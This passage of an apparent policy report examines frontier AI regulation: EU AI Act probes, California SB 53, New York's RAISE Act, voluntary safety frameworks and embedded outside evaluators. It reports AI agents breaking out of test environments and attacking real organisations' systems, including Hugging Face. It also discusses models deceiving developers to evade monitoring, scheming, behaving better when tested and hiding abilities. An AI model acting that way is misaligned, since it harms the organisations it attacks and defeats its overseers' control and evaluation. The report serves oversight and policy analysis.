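On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026 the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or a fine.

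That is quick by EU standards. The first GDPR fines over cookies came about two and a half years after that law became enforceable, while the Commission was close to formal proceedings here after four months. But both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves, so the speed doesn't show much about how well the AI Office would find a problem that a developer did not disclose. New York's financial regulator likewise tended to find false certificates only after a breach. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should cover the full range of risks.

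A fine could also make companies less willing to disclose the next incident. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but that duty helps only if hiding an incident is riskier than reporting it. The Commission could encourage disclosure by treating it as a reason for a lower penalty.

### Whether the Act covers a test that went wrong

The planned investigations depend on whether the Act covers incidents during testing, which its text leaves unclear. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on AI before a company puts it on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

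A practical argument supports the lawyers' reading. Regulators want developers to test a model's hacking ability before release, but the law discourages testing if a failed test exposes a company to a fine and skipping the test does not.

The Commission's side can make at least three arguments. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached the systems of real organisations. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and here the developers meant to keep the agents inside it. Second, the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That wording would be odd if nothing a company did during development could breach the Act. Third, the exemption covers only work done before release,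 so it would be hard to apply to a test of a model already on sale.

The second argument seems the strongest, at least for companies that already sell powerful models in the EU, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But the duty may apply to each model separately, in which case a company would have no such duty for an unreleased model, even if it sells others.

Lawyers foresaw the problem more than a year before the incidents. In April 2025, *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025) listed the Act's reach during development and the scope of the research exemption among the points that companies were struggling with. The amending law of July 2026 changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this exemption.

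If the lawyers are right, the Act would apply fully to a frontier model only from its release and would mostly exclude the earlier months, when the developer first discovers what the model can do. A developer could also keep its most dangerous model for internal use and have very few obligations to the EU. If the Commission is right, it can question how a company contains its experiments, even those in California. A company facing a fine of up to 3% of its turnover would have good reason to challenge it, so the EU's courts may end up deciding who is right.

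## California, New York and voluntary commitments: what AI developers published and did

European officials can already fine the companies that train the most capable models. In the United States, those companies answer mainly to a few state laws and their own voluntary commitments. The commitments came first, and one had a deadline, the closest thing in AI to the deadlines Visa set for merchants.

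### The Seoul pledge and its February 2025 deadline

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That summit opened on 10 February 2025, almost nine months later, and nobody could fine a company for missing the deadline.

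The table sorts the sixteen by when they first published a framework.

| First framework | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pledge, from September 2023 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| Mid-2024 | Naver | 1 |
| First ten days of February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft) | 6 |
| None at the deadline | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

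The pledge can't have caused the first three frameworks, because they already existed. Of the other thirteen companies, one published a framework early, six published in the last days before the deadline and six published none. xAI replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025, half a year late. Four more companies signed after the summit in Seoul. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a published policy, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none.

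This looks much like the websites that rewrote their privacy policies in the last month before the GDPR applied, and here too the publication date may not show when the work was finished. Companies that promise to publish by a summit have a reason to wait for it, because ministers and journalists are paying attention then, so some of the six may have finished in the autumn and held their work back. But the companies that published nothing had the same nine months, and writing a framework requires no outside assessor and almost no money by this industry's standards.

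A company can also publish a framework that falls short of its pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the sixteen companies against the pledge after the deadline and found that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of it. Most of sixteen is at least nine, and only six had no framework, so at least three of the companies that published one also fell short in the group's view. The group campaigns for stricter conduct by AI companies, and a company could fail its check by omitting one item.

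The earlier voluntary commitments on safety and security that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023 show a similar pattern. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%. These scores are better evidence of what companies published than of what they did, because a company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would get a zero.

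### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 turned the voluntary framework into a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, giving developers only three months to prepare. That was probably enough, since the major developers already published frameworks, as the legislature noted. The main change for them was that breaking their own framework became illegal.

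The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, and must comply with it. These topics include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what the company does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of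 certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model that a company keeps for its own use does not need a report, but the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

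Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after they discover it, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
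- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

The law also adds whistleblower protections, but only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law. Employees who qualify get fairly strong protection. If one shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates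 to anyone who uses it.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties under the law but faces no fine for ignoring them.

That ceiling is low. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the smallest that counts as large, takes in about $9.6 million a week. If a safeguard delayed a release by a week and cost the company a tenth of that week's sales, skipping it would save almost as much as the maximum fine, so the company would lose little even if the state were certain to find out. A company ten times the size would save ten times as much and face the same maximum fine. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $15 million for the smaller company and $150 million for the larger one. However, SB 53 sets its limit per violation,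 and a court could find several violations in one release.

### An audit requirement that did not survive

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits by independent third parties. The enacted law does not require them, though the summary on LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site, still describes them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

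Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risk, and its transparency reports must state how much they were involved. A company could truthfully report that they were not involved at all. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year mostly supports this argument.

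### GPT-5.3-Codex and a promise with two readings

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Chief executive Sam Altman described it as the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but announced extra monitoring and limits on access to advanced capabilities as a precaution.

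Within days, the Midas Project alleged that the release had broken California's law. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that a high cybersecurity rating is not enough on its own to trigger the safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the safety report published with the model clarified the intent.

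OpenAI kept its promise under its own reading, but under the Midas Project's reading it broke both the promise and the law. SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but not a failure to follow its framework, so an honest misreading would not obviously be a defence.

The clarification raises another problem. A company that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and justify the change. A note in a model's safety report would trigger this duty if it quietly loosened the framework, but not if it only explained what the framework always meant. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of note they are reading, and the company wrote both the report and the framework.

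The dispute also shows how the law could make frameworks worse. When frameworks were voluntary, a company that broke a precise promise risked only embarrassment. Now it can be fined for breaking a precise promise but probably not a vague one, so companies have a reason to rewrite their frameworks with more room for judgement. The duty to justify changes in public discourages this, as does some firms' wish to look careful. One ambiguous clause is too little evidence to show which effect is stronger.

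By early December 2026, California's attorney general did not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53, in this case or any other. He may have found no breach, he may still be looking into it, or his office may lack staff with the time and expertise to argue about what a technical framework means.

### The break-in that the law did not cover

KQED reported that OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released, took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI system breaking into another company without human direction is close to the scenario lawmakers had in mind when they wrote these laws.

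SB 53 did not cover the first rogue AI hacks. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, considered this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

This follows from the definitions. As far as is publicly known, nobody was killed or hurt, which rules out the incidents that depend on injury. To count as a catastrophic risk that came true, the damage would have to exceed $1 billion, so an autonomous attack that destroyed $900 million of property and injured no one would not qualify. A model that deceives its developer can count without any damage, but breaking out of a test environment is not clearly deception, and a company can dispute whether the test was designed to provoke the behaviour. OpenAI also did not yet owe the public a transparency report on one of the models, because it was unreleased.

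The law may still apply indirectly. A large developer's framework has to cover the risk that a model it uses internally will get around human oversight. The attorney general could sue OpenAI if it failed to follow its own published procedures for containing such a model. Proving that would take internal records, and the public knows about the incident mainly because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to talk about it.

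A month later OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, called for California to go further than that law. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could also help the company by hindering competitors. Concern for safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives. A company that asks for a law doesn't have to do anything differently until legislators pass it, so the request is weak evidence that OpenAI has changed its conduct.

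The break-in also makes it harder to claim that published frameworks have reduced risk. OpenAI and Anthropic, the first two companies to publish frameworks, in 2023, are also the two that disclosed in July that their models had broken into outside systems. This doesn't show that frameworks are useless, because these companies have some of the most capable models, which are the most able to escape, and they may also look harder for such incidents and admit them more readily. Similarly, US hospitals with more security technology reported more breaches. The record cannot show how many incidents the frameworks prevented.

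Official figures will not help much at first because they will be anonymised totals. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general on whistleblower reports. By the same date the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change who the law covers. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer and colleagues (2026) treat the law mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy. They want California to get enough information about serious incidents and to build up its capacity for outside assessment. On their view, a first year without fines is not a failure, but it is a fairly serious failure if the most important incident that year did not have to be reported.

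### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version banned large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A company could have broken that rule even if its paperwork was in order, because the rule concerned the danger of the model.

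Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text drops the ban on releasing dangerous models. It also lowers the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment postponed the law's start by about nine months, from March 2026 (90 days after the original signing) to 1 January 2027.

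The result is close to California's law, with some important differences. The New York column is based on the amending bill published by the New York State Senate.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident happened |
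| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years, with a share of the regulator's costs |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
| Required outside audit | No | No |
| First state report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

New York's reporting deadline is harder to evade than the 72-hour deadline in the state's cybersecurity rule for banks, because the clock also starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. But New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have been reportable under this law either. The regulator can write further reporting rules, which may be the quickest way to cover such incidents.

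That regulator is a new office inside NYDFS, the department that fined EyeMed and Healthplex for certifying compliance they had not achieved. It inherits staff who can recognize a false compliance statement. Developers pay its running costs in proportionate shares, which should spare it some of the staff shortages that weakened enforcement of the GDPR. Its start has been slow, however. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, a little over three months before the law applies.

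New York's attorney general, Letitia James, handles penalties for breaking the main duties and announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Large developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A company that doesn't register can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the fees it owes, so developers that sell to New Yorkers will presumably register.

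Most large developers will probably look compliant on the day New York's RAISE Act takes effect, since a framework written for California covers most of what the act requires. That would not count as anticipatory compliance with the act. The extra work will be meeting the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and nobody will know whether companies can do that until one of them has a reportable incident.

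New York legislators are already discussing a stronger version of the RAISE Act. It would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority over how companies develop models and possibly limit companies' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Audits would show more clearly than any existing duty whether companies keep their promises, but they would require a supply of auditors.

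### Federal attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway later that month. An executive order cannot repeal a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling, and by early December 2026 neither appeared to have struck down California's law or New York's.

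Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally prefers light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state rules.

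In the timing model, the threat of an override is part of q, the chance that a duty disappears. It has probably had little effect on the frameworks, because they cost little to write and the leading companies had them before any law required it. It matters more for expensive requirements a state might add. A company has little reason to pay for an audit in 2027 to prepare for a New York law that Congress could cancel in 2028.

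An override could also be partial. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it and to any federal contract that strictly conflicts with it, and California may accept federal incident reports in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. Congress could adopt something like SB 53 for the whole country and bar states from going further. Developers would keep publishing frameworks, but New York's audit requirement would be pre-empted. Americans for Responsible Innovation was warning against this outcome, which would be attractive to a company that already complies with SB 53.

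### Action that no law required

Anthropic provided the clearest recent case of a company doing more than the law demands. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the main and most expensive stage of building a model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time for security and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

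Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act can require a pause unless a company's own framework promises one. During a six-week pause, computers that could be training a new model are used for something else while competitors carry on, so pausing is better evidence of a company's intent than publishing another document.

Anthropic's six-week training delay may remove little risk, because smaller-scale research continues there and other companies have not stopped. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate depends on the group's model of AI progress and does not count what Anthropic might learn about security in those six weeks. Still, it suggests that one company can change little alone, even when it keeps a voluntary commitment.

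## Outside assessors for frontier AI: how many there are, who pays them and what they can see

Neither California nor New York requires outside audits, so outsiders mostly get access to frontier AI companies on terms the companies have agreed to. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let small teams of assessors work on their premises.

### Who the assessors are

The best-known assessor is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do and reviews what companies claim about their safety. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which AI models covertly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it runs. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent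 evaluators* (2026).

Governments have assessors too. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, but companies take part voluntarily. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but its safety staff is small, so it plans to use specialist firms. It will therefore draw on the same small group of experts.

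Until recently, outside assessors mostly tested models shortly before release. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was run on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities without more and harder tasks. METR still judged, based partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

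Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests also come too late. The Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Some risks depend on the company as much as the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.

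### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, although Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

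A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The table compares them with the METR team at Anthropic, using the terms the companies and assessors have made public.

| Assessor and company | Main task | Staff and time | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks from Anthropic's models | Six people, ongoing | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Check whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people, four months | Redactions, plus a rule on staff conversations |
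| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | | Redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse model internals during training | | Redactions and possible delays |

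The rule on staff conversations bars Apollo from publishing what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no other proof, Apollo must leave it out. It may still say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps gossip and misunderstandings out of published reports, but it also lets OpenAI block embarrassing testimony that Apollo cannot establish independently.

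Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about it. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so a similar model could fall under this restriction. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, including any findings Transluce cannot publish.

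Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but argued that they fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It may get broader access, because it and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

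### Agreement without much confidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what outside assessment can establish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. It gives four reasons: the models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret, their known behavioural flaws are unlikely to do much harm, a severe hidden flaw is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the damage from most remaining problems.

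*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's training methods or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

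METR therefore accepted the conclusion while relying on one layer of the argument. That layer weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow. A reader who remembers only that METR agreed the risk was low could easily apply that verdict to a later model, for which its main support might no longer hold.

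The review was also fairly light. METR worked only from the internal version of the report, so it could judge whether the argument held together but could not check the facts behind it. Still, that version included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

An earlier review also found a plausible conclusion with poor support. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, partly on the basis of a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its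 own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field.

In two documents published on 5 November, METR looked more deeply at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone with access to the private report could have compared it with Anthropic's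 public statement.

However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its main conclusions. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping competitors. METR was able to disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence they removed. In the separate October review, by contrast, Anthropic had the right to veto the whole document and redacted nothing. Deeper access exposes assessors to more trade secrets, so companies may withhold more of the evidence from the public.

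METR has reviewed three sections of Anthropic's reports in 2026 and accepted the company's conclusion about risk each time. This could be because the risk was low or because METR was reluctant to disagree. METR's specific and unflattering criticisms make reluctance less likely. But nobody knows what METR or Anthropic would do if an assessor concluded that the risk was high.

### The EU rule and its exception

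The EU's Code of Practice comes closer than the California or New York laws to requiring outside evaluators. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for serious risks, in addition to their own tests. The two main exceptions are for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed and for a company that searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

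The second exception is sensible in a market this small, because otherwise a shortage of evaluators could block a release or push companies towards unqualified ones. But the company partly controls whether its search succeeds. If it offers two weeks of access and no right to publish, careful evaluators may refuse, and the company can truthfully report that it found nobody. The AI Office could reduce this problem by asking to see the terms offered. The exception also weakens demand for evaluators, which would otherwise draw more people into the work. The Pentagon's plan to manage its shortage of defence assessors with waivers had a similar flaw.

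### Proposals for audits and compliance reviews

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation instead of mainly assessing a particular system. At the top level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level, which it equates with the best practice of the time, for frontier AI in general, and the second for the most advanced developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

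METR's work inside Anthropic looks like a move towards the second level, since it involves more private information and covers the company as well as its models. Transluce's six-week pilot is narrower and probably belongs nearer the first. Labelling each assessment with its level would help readers, who currently have to study the terms of two announcements of "embedded" assessors to find out how much they differ.

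Brundage and colleagues also propose a scheme to accredit auditors, with tiers and specialities, and a nonprofit that audits the auditors and can remove their accreditation. They model this nonprofit on the PCAOB, which oversees the accountants who audit listed companies in the US. The government would approve its standards. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and standard contract terms would stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence from such a system but would also be subject to its oversight.

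Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, consider the narrower question of whether a company follows its own safety framework. They distinguish this kind of compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework itself is good enough. A company with a weak framework could pass a compliance review every year. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to compliance reviews when the paper appeared.

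The reviewer can use the framework as written, or first translate it into a list of specific controls and check each one. The second method takes more work but would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and its critics read the same clause differently. To turn that clause into a yes-or-no check, a reviewer would have had to ask OpenAI what it meant, ideally before the release. California now makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, so such reviews would also produce evidence that the attorney general could use, which may make companies less willing to commission them.

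In the cheapest version of a review that the paper describes, one of the big four accounting firms reads structural documents such as organisation charts, and the company discloses only that a review took place and delays nothing, whatever the reviewer finds. That would be close to compliance on paper only. In the most thorough version, accountants work with technical experts, inspect systems and interview staff every year, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain releases until it complies in key areas.

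Even the thorough version has the same timing problem as payment card certificates, because a developer may release several models between two annual reviews.

### What the Gujarat trial would change

The Gujarat trial remains the best experiment on auditors' incentives. The market for AI assessors has adopted hardly any of the changes it tested: random assignment of auditors, flat fees from a central pool, surprise re-checks and pay for accuracy.

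The central pool was meant to stop auditors depending on the firms they audited. AI assessors have partly solved that problem by refusing fees. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially.

But an assessor that takes no money still depends on the company to renew its access. It has less to lose than a Gujarat auditor, whose livelihood was at stake, but it can't do its work without access, which also attracts donors and staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also points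 to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which an accountant might have to treat as a conflict of interest.

Random assignment would be fairly easy to copy for routine reviews if companies agreed to a shared list of assessors, although it makes less sense where only one or two groups have the right skills. The surprise re-checks would be harder to copy, because a second AI assessor would need the same access as the first and would have to judge for itself questions that have no single right answer.

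OpenAI may have unintentionally created a rough way to check outside assessors against one another. METR, Apollo and Transluce are examining, from different angles and at about the same time, whether its models misbehave and whether its tests would detect it. If one of them finds a serious problem that the others should have seen, outsiders will learn something about how reliable each assessment is. This comparison works only if the assessors do not coordinate their conclusions first and if redactions leave enough to compare.

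### How many assessors it would take

The number of full-time assessors that frontier AI needs depends on the number of assessments a year, A, and the staff-weeks each one takes, w. If an assessor works 46 weeks a year,

$$\text{assessors} = \frac{A \times w}{46}$$

If twelve developers, roughly the number with published safety frameworks in 2025, each make four major releases a year, there are 48 releases a year. The staff-weeks in the first two rows of the table are guesses. The third row uses Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, in which six people work for four months, or about 104 staff-weeks.

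| Type of assessment | Staff-weeks each | Full-time assessors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick test before each release | 4 | 4 |
| Review of the written safety argument for each release | 12 | 13 |
| Investigation like Apollo's for each release | 104 | 109 |
| Permanent team of six at each developer | | 72 |
| Four permanent teams of six at each developer | | 288 |

The last row is based on one team for each of the four risk categories in *Frontier AI Auditing* (misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects). Even that total is about 4% of the 6,700 assessors that the Pentagon's certification programme would have needed.

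Money shouldn't be a serious obstacle either. If each assessor costs $400,000 a year (an invented figure), four teams cost a developer $9.6 million. That is about 2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer in California, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

The announced teams are still far smaller than this. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have twelve people between them, and the other three teams at OpenAI will add more. Closing the gap by hiring would be difficult because AI companies also want to employ the people who can do this work. Large accounting firms have plenty of auditors but few who can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, which is presumably why Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing them with evaluation groups. Extra staff also help only if they can write tests the model cannot pass, and METR's experience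 with Mythos 5 suggests this is getting harder.

Strict independence rules would shrink the pool further. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. The safeguard is reasonable, but the field needs a few hundred specialists and would lose some of its best candidates for a year or more at a time.

Security limits how many outsiders a company will let in, because every group that holds a developer's secrets is another place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models in March, and that others had probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that neither group got anything sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. Homewood and colleagues cite 247 security incidents at public companies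 between 2000 and 2020 that involved third parties. Assessors can reduce the risk of theft by working on the company's own devices and premises, as METR does at Anthropic, but this also lets the company control the conditions under which they work.

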